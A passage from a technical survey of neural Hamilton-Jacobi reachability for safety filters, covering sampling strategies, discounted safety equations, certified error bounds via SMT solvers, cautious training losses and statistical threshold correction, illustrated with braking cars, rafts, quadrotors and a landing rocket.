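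On the quadrotor, the resulting controller kept 92.4 percent of random starts safe, compared with 87.2 percent for uniform sampling and 94.6 percent for training with labels. On the 40-variable system, the error in the value function was less than a fifth of the error from training with labels. But on the racing car, the method reached only 71.9 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for training with labels. Park and Tu suspect the simulation causes this, because the car's equations contain terms divided by the speed and its square, so small errors grow quickly and the trajectories drift to states the real car would not visit. Discarding or clipping these states didn't help, because the remaining samples then clustered in the wrong places.

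Another way is to start at the edge of the tube. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* looks for trajectories that only just stay safe. Such a trajectory touches the edge of the unsafe set without crossing it, so at that moment it moves along the edge. Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory satisfies, then gives the control at each earlier moment.

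For the braking car without a disturbance, the only such contact is the car standing still with its bumper at the wall. Under full braking, the car was moving at $5s$ metres per second $s$ seconds earlier and was $2.5s^2$ metres from the wall. Its path is therefore $p = v^2/10$, which is exactly the edge of the tube. In general, the program finds many contact points by gradient descent, traces a path back from each and adds the states on it to the training samples. The principle gives only necessary conditions, so some paths may not lie on the true edge. Those paths waste samples but don't put wrong labels into the training.

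The test system is a racing car with eight state variables, driven around an oval at the limit of its tyres' grip. The paper reports faster training, fewer failures and a better reconstruction of the safe set than with uniform samples. It also reports a trial in a real car with a human driver. The filter needs about 3 milliseconds per decision. The theory covers a control input but no disturbance.

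### Hamiltonians without a formula

All the methods above that use the residual need the Hamiltonian at every sample. The Hamiltonian has a closed form if the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and have separate limits, as they did for the two aircraft. The best inputs are then at their limits. Li and colleagues treat systems without such a closed form, such as a pursuer that uses energy in proportion to the square of its effort. Their program searches numerically for the best control and worst disturbance at every sample.

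Li and colleagues prove that training doesn't require differentiating through this search, which would take time and memory. At the optimum, either a small change in an input has no first-order effect on the Hamiltonian, or the input is at a limit and stays there when the network's weights change slightly. The program can therefore hold both inputs constant when it computes how the Hamiltonian changes with the weights. For example, $\max_u\,(pu - u^2/2)$ equals $p^2/2$, with the best $u$ equal to $p$. Its derivative in $p$ is $p$. Differentiating $pu - u^2/2$ with $u$ held fixed gives $u$, which also equals $p$ at the optimum.

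The proof assumes that the best pair of inputs is unique, but this fails where the value function is flat. In a two-variable, energy-limited pursuit game, the volume of the learned tube differed from that of a grid solution by 0.11 percent.

### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error in a simulator and usually maximises a sum of rewards. Safety depends on the worst moment instead. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Jaime Fisac and co-authors adapted the standard equation to it. For a system that moves in discrete steps, with $x'$ the state that control $u$ produces next, they use

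$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma\,\min\big\{\,l(x),\; \max_u V(x')\,\big\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$, the equation is the braking car's recursion without a horizon. For smaller $\gamma$, it mixes in the present distance $l(x)$, so the future counts for less. With a disturbance, $\max_u \min_d$ replaces $\max_u$.

The right-hand side is an update rule that turns any candidate function into a new one. Suppose two candidates differ by at most $e$ at every state. Taking the maximum over the controls can't increase this difference, and neither can taking the minimum with the same $l(x)$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it, so the new functions differ by at most $\gamma e$. Repeated updates therefore bring all bounded starting guesses together, and only one function can stay unchanged. This rules out the unwanted constant solutions of the stationary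 equation. For example, if $V = -10$ everywhere, then at any state where $l(x) > -10$ the update gives $(1-\gamma)\,l(x) - 10\gamma$, which is greater than $-10$. Since the equation doesn't contain time, its solution depends only on the state and needs no horizon.

But the solution can be higher than the true value $V^*$ and is never lower. Putting $V^*$ into the right-hand side gives $(1-\gamma)\,l + \gamma V^*$, which is at least $V^*$ because the closest approach can't exceed the present distance. Repeating the update can't lower the result. This error is dangerous because a state that leads to a crash can have a positive value.

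We can add up the discounted distances by hand for the braking car under the worst disturbance, using steps of 0.1 seconds. The table shows where the tube's edge lies at 20 m/s and how many updates it takes to shrink an initial error a hundredfold.

| $\gamma$ per step | Edge of the tube at 20 m/s | Updates for a hundredfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.6 m | 44 |
| 0.99 | 42.4 m | 459 |
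| 0.999 | 49.2 m | 4,603 |
| 1 | 50 m | no guarantee |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a car 45 metres from the wall counts as safe, even though it would hit the wall at about 6 m/s under full braking. The bias is worse when danger is far off. The boat with the weak motor eventually goes over the weir wherever it starts, but at the same $\gamma$ its discounted value is $x - 4.95$, so every boat more than 5 metres above the weir looks safe.

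The discount by $e^{-\lambda s}$ described earlier has the opposite weakness. It leaves the edge in place, because multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign, but it loses the margin of the safe states.

*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of $\gamma$ as a trade-off between stability and accuracy. The result needed for safety lies at $\gamma = 1$, where the argument for convergence no longer holds. A neural network adds a further problem, because it can only approximate each update. Training is harder still with an opponent, because the value estimate, the controller and the adversary all change at once, and each learns from the other two. This may explain part of ISAACS's tiny unsafe set in the pursuit game, but the discount also shrinks the set, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

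### Working backward without a discount

A finite-horizon problem needs no discount, because the end condition fixes the solution. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) combine a finite horizon with training on simulated steps. They divide the horizon into windows and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. Each finished network stays fixed and serves as the end condition for the window before it.

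Within a window, the program chooses inputs by comparing simulated steps instead of computing slopes. For each input, it simulates one step with that input at its upper limit and one at its lower limit, and compares the values of the two resulting states. It uses the better limit for control inputs and the worse one for disturbances. A second network learns to imitate these choices, which replaces the contest between two learning players with ordinary supervised learning. Half of the targets for the value network come from single steps under the probed inputs and half from longer simulations under the imitating network. Before fixing a window, the program corrects the window's values against further simulations, with a larger penalty for unsafe states marked as safe.

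The longest test extends the horizon to 8 seconds on the narrow road where two cars must pass a stranded vehicle. From ordinary starting positions, the learned controls brought both cars to their goals in 99.7 percent of runs, compared with 2.5 percent for the label-based method and 3.5 percent for a reinforcement-learning baseline. The paper's table also lists a false-positive rate of 100 percent for the new method, but every starting state in the test was safe by design, so only the 286 failures among 100,000 runs could count toward that rate.

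In another test, the thirteen-variable quadrotor had to fly through a gate in a wall. It succeeded from only 4.8 percent of random starts, mostly because from the other starts gravity makes it exceed a limit on vertical speed whatever the control does. A careful search with model predictive control succeeded from 2.1 percent.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues also raced a model car. The network's input was an overhead picture of the track, 128 by 128 pixels, plus the car's speed and a few other measurements, over 16,000 numbers in total. They trained it on 20 simulated tracks. On tracks it had not seen, the filtered car had no collisions in 50 runs at an average of 9.2 m/s. The same controller without the filter crashed in 48 percent of runs. On a real remote-controlled car at up to 1.5 m/s, the filtered car completed ten laps without a collision, although commands arrived about 50 milliseconds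 late. The unfiltered controller collided three times in its first lap. The overhead picture came from a map built in advance and the car's position from motion-capture cameras, so the test didn't include perception errors.

The probing tests each input only at its limits. In continuous time this doesn't change the result if the inputs enter the dynamics linearly, but in discrete time the best control can lie between the limits. Without a disturbance, the restriction can only lower the computed value, which is cautious. With a disturbance, the restriction applies to the disturbance too, so the computed value is no longer guaranteed to be cautious.

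Lee and colleagues obtain a contraction without a discount. They estimate the change over time with a step $\Delta$ and the change along the motion with a separate step $\delta$, which turns the variational inequality into

$$V(x,t) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\;\; (1-\beta)\,V(x, t+\Delta) + \beta \max_u V\big(x + \delta f(x,u),\, t\big)\Big\}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \delta}$$

The previous stage already gives the value at $t + \Delta$, so only the second value is unknown. Its weight $\beta$ is below 1, so the same argument as for $\gamma$ gives a unique solution at each time. For the weak boat with time $\tau$ left, the equation gives exactly $x - 0.5\tau$, because the errors from the two steps cancel. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact scheme converges to the viscosity solution as both steps shrink to zero.

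They also quote a general bound on approximation errors. If the network's fit and its choice of control are each off by at most $e$, the resulting policy's value is eventually off by at most $(1+2\beta)\,e/(1-\beta)^2$. With equal steps, $\beta$ is one half and the bound is $8e$. With a contraction factor of 0.99, it would be about 30,000 times $e$. However, each of these bounds applies only to a single time, and an error at one time carries over in full to the time before it.

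To avoid marking unsafe states as safe, the networks learn from the smaller of two estimates, one from this equation and one from a simulated trajectory. On the vertical drone, the quadrotor and the 40-variable system, Lee and colleagues report results competitive with methods that train on the residual. On the two systems where they checked the edge of the set, their method was more accurate and depended less on the learning rate. They don't include a disturbance.

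### How the methods compare

| Method | Most state variables tested | Disturbance? | Horizon | Guarantee claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from trial flights (Feng, Qiu and Bansal) | 40 | no | fixed, about 1 s | statistical limit on unsafe states in the corrected safe set |
| Labels against an adversary (Teoh and colleagues) | 20 | yes | fixed, 1 to 3 s | none |
| Steered trajectories (Park and Tu) | 500 | yes | fixed | none |
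| Sampling at the edge (*Boundary Sampling*) | 8 | no | fixed | conditions on the sampled trajectories, not on the learned set |
| Numerical Hamiltonian (Li and colleagues) | 50 | yes | fixed | exact training gradient, if the best inputs are unique |
| Time windows (Feng, Sahin and colleagues) | 80 | yes | fixed, up to 8 s | statistical limit, as in the first row |
| Contraction by discretisation (Lee and colleagues) | 40 | no | fixed | convergence of the exact scheme |
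| Discounted equation with reinforcement learning (ISAACS) | 80, with large errors | yes | none: one stationary set | unique solution for $\gamma < 1$, but with a biased edge |

The entries for 40, 80 and 500 variables all come from the system in which one variable drives the others. That system splits into two-variable problems that a grid can solve, so these tests measure how well a network finds a simple structure. The quadrotor is the better test of scale because it has no such structure.

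Its one-second horizon may be long enough that a longer one would give the same result. The tested region extends 3 metres from the pillar in each direction, so a quadrotor flying straight at the pillar at 5 m/s arrives in about half a second, and a slow one has time to turn away. This is a rough estimate, because there is no thirteen-dimensional grid solution to check it against.

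## Proving how wrong a learned safe set can be

A neural value function is never exact, and a small error at the edge of the tube can cause a crash. Suppose a network's value for the braking car is 2 metres too high everywhere. The safety filter brakes when the learned value reaches zero, when the true value is already −2. At 20 m/s the filter brakes 48 metres from the wall instead of 50, and under the worst disturbance the car hits the wall at 4 m/s. If the learned value is 2 metres too low, the filter brakes at 52 metres and the car stops 2 metres from the wall.

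Test drives can easily miss the dangerous error. Without a disturbance, full braking from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, so a car that brakes 48 metres from the wall stops 8 metres short. It crashes only if a steady disturbance pushes it forward at more than about 0.83 m/s², and the disturbance can reach 1 m/s². A thousand drives in ordinary wind could therefore all end safely.

### A raft that only looks safe

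DeepReach's training loss averages the residual over random states, and this average can be tiny while the value is badly wrong. Suppose a raft drifts towards a weir at 1 metre per second, and its crew can only paddle sideways, at up to 1 metre per second. Let $x$ be the distance to the weir, $z$ the distance from midstream and $\tau$ the time left. Paddling sideways makes no difference, so the true value is $V = x - \tau$. Now consider

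$$W = x - \min\{\tau,\; |z|\}$$

The Hamiltonian is $-W_x + |W_z|$. Where $|z|$ is less than $\tau$, $W$ doesn't change with time and its slopes in $x$ and $z$ are 1 and ±1, so the Hamiltonian is zero. Where $|z|$ is greater than $\tau$, $W$ rises by 1 per second and the Hamiltonian is −1. The equation therefore holds everywhere except on the creases, and $W$ also meets the end condition. But for a raft in midstream, 5 metres above the weir with 10 seconds left, $W$ is 5 and the true value is −5.

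$W$ fails the viscosity test at the ridge along midstream, where a flat function touches it from above and gives $D_t\varphi + H = -1$. Random samples almost never land on the ridge. A smooth network would round it off and spread the violation over a narrow strip. If the strip is 1 centimetre wide in a river 20 metres wide, the average residual is about 0.00025 metres per second, but the value is still wrong by nearly 10 metres.

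Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that when there is no disturbance, false solutions of this kind always err on the dangerous side, by being too high. Any function with limited slope that meets the end condition and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is at least as high as the true value. The proof requires the Hamiltonian to be convex in the slopes, and a disturbance can make it non-convex. The balloon problem had only a disturbance, and its false solution was too low.

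The learned control also tends to steer the system towards the faulty states, because it climbs the learned function. A raft that starts 3 metres from midstream paddles to the middle in 3 seconds and stays on the ridge for the remaining 7, while $W$ falls by 1 metre per second. The total fall of 7 metres equals the error at the start, where $W$ is 2 and the true value is −5. Jang and Xiao show that, if a function never exceeds $l$, the total violation along the trajectory under its own control is at least as large as its overestimate. A safety proof therefore has to bound the residual wherever trajectories go, including places that random samples rarely hit.

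### From the largest residual to the largest error

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a bound on the largest residual to limit the error. They write the equation in Mitchell's form, $D_tV + \min\{0, H\} = 0$. Suppose that at every state and time the network $V_\theta$ satisfies

$$|V_\theta(x,T) - l(x)| \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad |D_tV_\theta + \min\{0,H\}| \le \varepsilon_2$$

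Then its error satisfies

$$|V_\theta(x,t) - V(x,t)| \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t)$$

A short argument covers the dangerous direction. Let the vehicle follow the learned control from state $x$ at time $t$. Whatever the disturbance does, $V_\theta$ changes at a rate of at least $D_tV_\theta + H$, which is at least $-\varepsilon_2$. By time $s$ it has therefore fallen by at most $\varepsilon_2(s-t)$. Now hold the state reached at time $s$ fixed and let only the clock run to $T$. Since $\min\{0,H\}$ is never positive, $D_tV_\theta$ is at least $-\varepsilon_2$, so the learned value falls by at most another $\varepsilon_2(T-s)$. At time $T$ it is within $\varepsilon_1$ of $l$. Adding the three amounts gives

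$$l(\xi(s)) \;\ge\; V_\theta(x,t) - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2(T-t)$$

This holds at every moment $s$, so the learned control guarantees that closest approach, and the true value can't be lower. For the upper bound, suppose the disturbance is always the worst one according to $V_\theta$, and the game is frozen whenever that keeps the learned value lower. The learned value can then rise by at most $\varepsilon_2$ per second, whatever the control does.

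Solanki and colleagues prove the bound differently, using two auxiliary games. Their theorem about these games is false as stated, because one of the auxiliary values doesn't satisfy the equation they give for it when the system never moves. The bound is still correct, and no smaller one is possible, because adding $\varepsilon_2(T-t)$ to the true value function gives a function whose residual is exactly $\varepsilon_2$ and whose error equals the bound.

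To use the bound, an engineer treats a state as safe only if the learned value exceeds $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$. This threshold grows with the horizon, so the bound loosens over time, as forward enclosures do for a different reason, the wrapping effect. If $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.1 m/s for the braking car, the $\varepsilon_2$ term adds 0.75 metres to the threshold for a horizon of 7.5 seconds and 360 metres for an hour. Unlike the exact method, the bound therefore cannot prove safety for every horizon.

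If the residual $D_tV_\theta + H$ is never negative, the learned value never has to fall, and the horizon term disappears, as in the argument for the braking car.

The bound also holds only if trajectories stay where the residual has been checked, which in practice is a finite box of states. A car that starts inside the box may speed up past its edge, where the network has no proven accuracy, and the bound then no longer applies. The checked region must therefore be larger than the certified region, or the proof must show separately that the learned control keeps the system inside the box.

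### Proving the bound with a solver

More random samples can't establish $\varepsilon_2$, because the residual may exceed it between sampled points. Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. Their formula is true if, somewhere in the region, the residual exceeds $\varepsilon_2$ or the end condition is off by more than $\varepsilon_1$. To build it, they write the whole network and its derivatives as explicit expressions.

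dReal divides the region into boxes, bounds the expressions on each and discards every box that can't contain a counterexample. For formulas with sines and products, no algorithm can always decide the question exactly, so dReal works with a small tolerance. A counterexample it reports may therefore be spurious, but if it finds none, none exists.

When dReal finds a counterexample, training resumes with 10 percent of the samples drawn near that point, and dReal runs the check again. The training loss also includes the largest residual in each batch, because a large residual in one region determines the bound for the whole function.

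The published test computes the forward reachable set of a double integrator, $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = u$, from a disc of starting states over a horizon of 1. The same kind of equation describes this set, and the cautious error is again to make the set too large. The network has one hidden layer of 16 sine units. The table lists each attempt with its bound $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2T$.

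| Bound attempted | Training before the check | Time for the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

After the last counterexample, further training couldn't bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 is the final bound. The whole sequence took about three hours. The solver finds counterexamples quickly because it can stop at the first one, whereas a proof has to cover the entire region.

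The certified bound is large for this problem. The starting disc is the set where $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.5$ is at most zero, and raising that threshold by 0.243 would enlarge the disc's area by nearly half. Set propagation easily handles a linear system with two variables, so the example demonstrates the proof technique on a problem that didn't need it. A DeepReach network has 1,536 hidden units, about 100 times as many as this one, and Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network in practice.

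They add that an engineer can use a sampled estimate of the largest residual in the formula when a proof isn't feasible. The accuracy of the result then depends on the samples. For the raft, the estimate would be zero if every sample missed the strip.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, object that a certified residual gives a sound set but leaves the control policy uncertified. This matters because a proof that some safe control exists is of little use to a vehicle that applies a different one. For a smooth network, however, the argument above follows the learned control itself, so the bound also covers that control, provided the vehicle applies it continuously and stays in the checked region. A filter that acts only at intervals needs an extra allowance, as it did for the braking car.

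### Training the network to err low

In *ConDR*, Kendra Givens and co-authors replace DeepReach's symmetric loss with one that tends to push the remaining error to the cautious side. Write

$$r = -(D_tV_\theta + H)$$

for the speed at which the learned value falls under the best control and the worst disturbance. A positive $r$ can put the learned value above the true one. The main term of the new loss is

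$$\max\{0,\; r + \epsilon\}$$

This term is zero only if the learned value rises by at least a small margin $\epsilon$ per second. A residual that misses this target by less than $\epsilon$ still has the safe sign. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the rule that brakes 10 metres too late has $r = 4$ and a loss of $4 + \epsilon$, while the rule that brakes 10 metres too early has $r = -4$ and no loss.

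By itself, this term would favour a network that labels every state unsafe, since a learned value that falls steeply as the horizon lengthens satisfies it easily. The second term, $\min\{|r+\epsilon|,\; l - V_\theta\}$, prevents this by requiring one branch of the equation to be nearly exact at each state. A third term lightly penalises values of $r$ below $-\epsilon$. Where the closest approach is still well ahead, the published weights of 1, 1.2 and 0.15 penalise an error on the dangerous side about 1.6 times as heavily as an equal error on the cautious side.

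As in Park and Tu's method, the form of the network's output keeps $V_\theta$ from exceeding $l$. The terminal condition also holds exactly, so only the sign of $r$ depends on training.

Givens and co-authors prove that the exact solution $V_\epsilon$ of the shifted equation satisfies

$$V - \epsilon\,(T-t) \;\le\; V_\epsilon \;\le\; V$$

Its tube therefore contains the true one and is only slightly larger. They use $\epsilon = 0.02$ for the aircraft, whose collision radius is 0.25, and 0.085 for the quadrotor. But the theorem concerns the function that training aims for, which the trained network only approximates. Their second result, for the network, is that if $r$ is at most $\delta$ everywhere, the true tube lies inside the set where $V_\theta \le \delta T$. This is the dangerous half of the earlier bound, with $\varepsilon_1 = 0$.

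The paper estimates $\delta$ from 200,000 random states and times, taking a value just above the 99th percentile of the violations. With 99.9 percent confidence, the violation is then below $\delta$ on 99 percent of the sampled region. The theorem requires this on the whole region, and the remaining 1 percent could contain the raft's entire ridge. The paper states that the resulting tube isn't a formal certificate.

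The comparison below covers the two-aircraft game in relative coordinates (three variables) and absolute coordinates (six variables), three cooperating aircraft, and the thirteen-variable quadrotor, all with a one-second horizon. The DeepReach networks have the end condition built in. The true tube fills 8.6 percent of the region in the three-variable game and 7.4 percent in the six-variable game.

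| Measure | State variables | DeepReach | *MADR* | Lopsided loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe states marked safe | 3 | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% |
| Share of unsafe states marked safe | 6 | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Collisions from safe starts, learned pursuer | 3 | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Collisions from safe starts, learned pursuer | 6 | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Collisions from unverified starts | 9 | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
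| Collisions from unverified starts | 13 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Region filled by the shifted tube | 3 | 11.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Region filled by the shifted tube | 6 | 12.9% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Region filled by the shifted tube | 9 | 37.9% | 49.1% | 24.7% |
| Region filled by the shifted tube | 13 | 12.4% | 17.0% | 7.1% |

In the three-variable game, four of the five training runs produced no false safe states, and the 0.09 percent comes from the fifth. But the new method was slightly more cautious, marking 0.71 percent of safe states unsafe, compared with 0.59 percent for DeepReach. The filters intervened about equally often, except on the quadrotor, where the new filter acted in 1.4 percent of steps and DeepReach's in 0.6 percent.

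The shifted tubes are smaller because the violations are smaller. On the quadrotor, $\delta$ is 0.158 for the lopsided loss, 0.231 for DeepReach and 0.327 for *MADR*. DeepReach and *MADR* also need a shift of $\delta(T+1)$ instead of $\delta T$, because their networks can exceed $l$.

The collision figures are less reassuring than the false safe rates. In the six-variable game, the new network's value was at or below the true one at 99 percent of states, yet 7.8 percent of flights ended in a collision with the learned pursuer. Every start was verified as safe, so the collisions probably happened because the learned slopes or the filter's discrete steps produced controls that were wrong or late. On the quadrotor, DeepReach's filter hardly improved on the 8.5 percent of flights that collided with no filter, though a collision may have been unavoidable from some of the unverified starts.

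All the networks for the aircraft games trained for 15,000 iterations, compared with 110,000 in the original DeepReach work. DeepReach and *MADR* might have done better with longer runs, although the new network trained for the same number of iterations as they did.

Givens and co-authors also test whether their method does more than lower the value by a constant. They adjust each network's threshold until its false safe rate falls to 1 percent, then compare the tubes. In the three-variable game, the new tube fills 8.8 percent of the region and DeepReach's fills 9.0 percent. In the six-variable game, both fill 7.6 percent. Much of the gain in the six-variable game could therefore come from choosing the right threshold, but an engineer without the true solution wouldn't know how far to move the threshold.

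Tests with parts of the method removed show that much of the reduction in collisions comes from the guarantee $V_\theta \le l$. Adding only this guarantee to DeepReach cut collisions in the three-variable game from 4.6 to 1.9 percent against a pursuer that always turns towards the evader. Removing it from the full method raised collisions from zero to 9.0 percent. Without the second and third terms of the loss, the network marked every state unsafe. Adding *MADR*'s labels from simulated flights made the tube more accurate overall but raised the false safe rate from 0.09 to 1.72 percent, probably because the labels raise the value again.

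The margin also allows for errors in the model. If the real system's Hamiltonian differs from the model's by at most $\epsilon$, and $r$ is at most $-\epsilon$ everywhere, the learned tube still contains the real one. In tests with a faster pursuer and a slower evader than the model assumed, collision rates stayed roughly level until the relative speed error reached about $\epsilon$. A larger margin makes the tube larger.

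### One network for many arrangements of obstacles

Jang and Xiao apply a similar idea to a robot whose obstacles keep changing. Their network takes the positions and sizes of nearby discs as inputs, so it needs no retraining for a new scene. They train it to make the claimed safe set as large as possible, with a penalty on any state where the learned value can fall. They prove that, without a disturbance, the highest function that exactly satisfies the inequalities equals the true value on the safe set. Raising the learned value under these constraints is therefore meant to approach the true value from below.

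To limit the number of network inputs, they cap the distance function at a small constant, which doesn't change the safe set. Their car moves at 0.6 units per second for one second, and the cap is 0.2, so an obstacle more than 0.8 away provably can't affect the value. The network takes as input at most six discs within that distance. If there are more, the program replaces pairs of discs with a larger disc that covers both, which is conservative.

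The program can also search for counterexamples over all scenes at once, because the window describes every local arrangement with the same few numbers. It returns the worst violations it finds to training. On 2 million new points, 0.079 percent violated the inequality, compared with 0.22 percent without the search and 0.16 percent when training used more samples instead. Such a search doesn't prove that no violations remain.

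On a car with three state variables, the network had no false safe states beyond the grid's tolerance and no collisions in nine kinds of scene, and it recovered 96.7 to 99.9 percent of the true safe set. Each of the six competing methods failed at least once. The same network trained only on the symmetric loss recovered slightly more of the safe set, but had false safe states and a collision rate of up to 0.14 percent. In one crowded scene, however, the new method wrongly marked 784 grid points as safe. All of these points involved merged discs larger than any in training, and a check on the input range flagged them.

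A ten-variable quadrotor has no grid solution to compare with. The new network's collision rate on it was 0.004 percent among sparse obstacles and 0.16 percent among dense ones. The corresponding rates for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene were 0.10 and 0.29 percent. In the dense scenes the new network recovered only 79 percent of the reference safe set, largely because of the merged obstacles. Jang and Xiao do not claim formal soundness and leave a proof of the inequality to future work.

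### Certifying the control instead of the value

A certificate can hold even if the learned value function is inaccurate. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) use the learned network only to choose controls, then check directly what those controls do. They study discrete-time systems that must reach a target without failing on the way.

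The check first simulates the learned control from a state $\bar x_0$ without a disturbance and records the controls. Suppose the real start is within $\varepsilon_x$ of $\bar x_0$ and the disturbance never exceeds $\varepsilon_d$. Let $L_x$ be the most by which one step can magnify the distance between two states, and $L_d$ the corresponding factor for the disturbance. If the vehicle repeats the recorded controls, after $t$ steps it is within

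$$\Delta_t = L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x + \big(1 + L_x + \dots + L_x^{t-1}\big)\,L_d\,\varepsilon_d$$

of the simulated state. The program then takes the simulated distance to failure at each step and subtracts the most that it could change over a distance $\Delta_t$. If the result stays positive until the whole ball of possible states lies in the target, every start within $\varepsilon_x$ of $\bar x_0$ is certified. A poor value function can make the check fail, but it can't make it succeed wrongly.

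This is forward set propagation again, with a ball as the shape. The bound loosens quickly because the ball's radius is multiplied by the same factor at every step, whatever the direction of the error. For the braking car with steps of 0.1 seconds, $L_x$ is about 1.05. After 5 seconds, the formula bounds the error at 12 times its starting size, but the true maximum is about 5 times. After 10 seconds, the bound is 148 times and the true maximum is 10 times. The method suits tasks that end at a target, because the certificate has to hold only until the vehicle arrives.

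A second check replaces the balls with convex sets that follow the dynamics more closely. It searches those sets for the worst case by solving second-order cone programs, a class of convex optimisation problems. This check is slower than the first but can be less conservative. Both ran 10 times a second for balls of radius 0.1, over 15 steps for a drone race with twelve state variables and 30 steps for a highway manoeuvre with ten.

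In the drone race, one drone has to overtake another before a gate while the other's acceleration varies unpredictably by up to 0.1 m/s². The learned control succeeded from 89 percent of random starts in the learned set and from all sampled starts in the certified set. On the highway, the figures were 99 and 100 percent. Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starts and report success from every one, after excluding crashes that they attribute to low batteries and motion-capture failures. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures because it applies only to the disturbance in the model.

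Checking one ball takes little computation even in twelve dimensions, since the work grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Certifying a whole region takes far more, because it has to be covered with many balls. The largest cube that fits inside a ball of radius 0.1 in twelve dimensions has sides of about 0.058, so covering a box with sides of length 1 takes about $7\times10^{14}$ such cubes. The method is therefore most practical in flight, around the vehicle's present state, or for a small region chosen beforehand.

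### Verifying larger networks

Other researchers have looked for proofs that scale better than an SMT check of a sine network. In 2025, Yujie Yang and co-authors published a method for synthesising formally verified neural value functions. Jang and Xiao group it with CARe among the methods that retrain on counterexamples for one fixed problem. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray warn that such synthesis can have a gap when the dynamics are nonlinear, because the certificate then holds only for a piecewise-linear neural surrogate. A proven bound on the difference between the surrogate and the real dynamics would close the gap if the proof treated that difference as an extra disturbance, but the safe set would shrink as a result.

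Tabbara and colleagues compute sound bounds for each cell of a grid, without a neural network. For the discounted version of their problem, the bounds are valid after every iteration, so the computation can stop early. But memory use limits this approach to systems with a few state variables.

For a DeepReach network with thirteen inputs, none of these methods gives a proof over the whole region. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray certify learned sets for a ground robot statistically, by simulating its motion from random states. Their guarantee limits the probability that a random state in the set is unsafe, but doesn't rule out unsafe states.

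## A landing rocket: guarantees by sampling

In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) describe a rocket approaching its landing pad by six state variables: horizontal position, height, tilt, two velocities and the rate of rotation. DeepReach can learn the model's value function, but today's solvers can't prove a residual bound for a network that large. Lin and Bansal therefore test the network by simulating flights under the learned control from many random states, and use the failures to decide how much of the learned safe set to keep.

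### Raising the threshold

Write $\tilde V$ for the learned value, and let $J(x)$ be the closest approach to failure when the vehicle starts at $x$ and follows the learned control to the end of the horizon. The model has no disturbance, so one simulation gives $J(x)$. No control beats the best one, so $J(x) \le V(x)$ and a state with positive $J$ is safe. Now take the highest learned value of any state that fails:

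$$\delta = \max_x\,\{\tilde V(x) : J(x) \le 0\}$$

Every state with a learned value above $\delta$ is safe, and no lower threshold would guarantee this. Finding $\delta$ exactly would require checking every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate it:

1. Draw $N$ random states whose learned value is above the current threshold. At the start there is no threshold.
2. Simulate the learned control from each one.
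3. If any fail, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and go back to step 1 with new samples.
4. Stop when all $N$ survive.

This usually takes three or four rounds. For a goal such as the landing pad, low values are good, so the threshold moves down instead.

With a single threshold, the braking car brakes earlier than it needs to at speeds below 30 m/s. Without a disturbance, it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. Suppose a network has learned $p - 0.08v^2$ for speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 200 metres. At 30 m/s the network puts the edge at 72 metres, but the car needs 90, so $\delta$ is 18. Adding 18 metres at every speed makes the car brake 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, although 40 is enough, and 20 metres from it at 5 m/s, although 2.5 is enough.

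Lin and Bansal found the same problem with a car that steers around a disc. They deliberately stopped training after 8,000 iterations instead of 100,000, and the threshold was 0.3728, more than the disc's radius of 0.25. Most of the errors were near one heading, but the correction enlarged the tube at every heading. They then trained a second network to predict where the errors were, sorted the states into ten groups by its output, and found a threshold for each group. This made the recovered safe set 35 percent larger.

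### How many samples are enough

Suppose an unknown fraction $p$ of the states in a fixed set fail under the learned control. The chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures among $N$ independent samples is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{N-i}$$

This chance falls as $p$ rises. For a small number $\beta$, let $\varepsilon$ be the value of $p$ at which the sum equals $\beta$. If the true fraction were above $\varepsilon$, the probability of so few failures would be below $\beta$. An engineer who always claims $p \le \varepsilon$ by this rule therefore makes a false claim with probability at most $\beta$. When the claim is true, the fraction of truly unsafe states is also at most $\varepsilon$, because $J \le V$.

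With no failures the sum is just $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For a violation rate of 0.1 percent and $\beta = 10^{-6}$,

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 10^{-6}}{\ln 0.999} \approx 13{,}809$$

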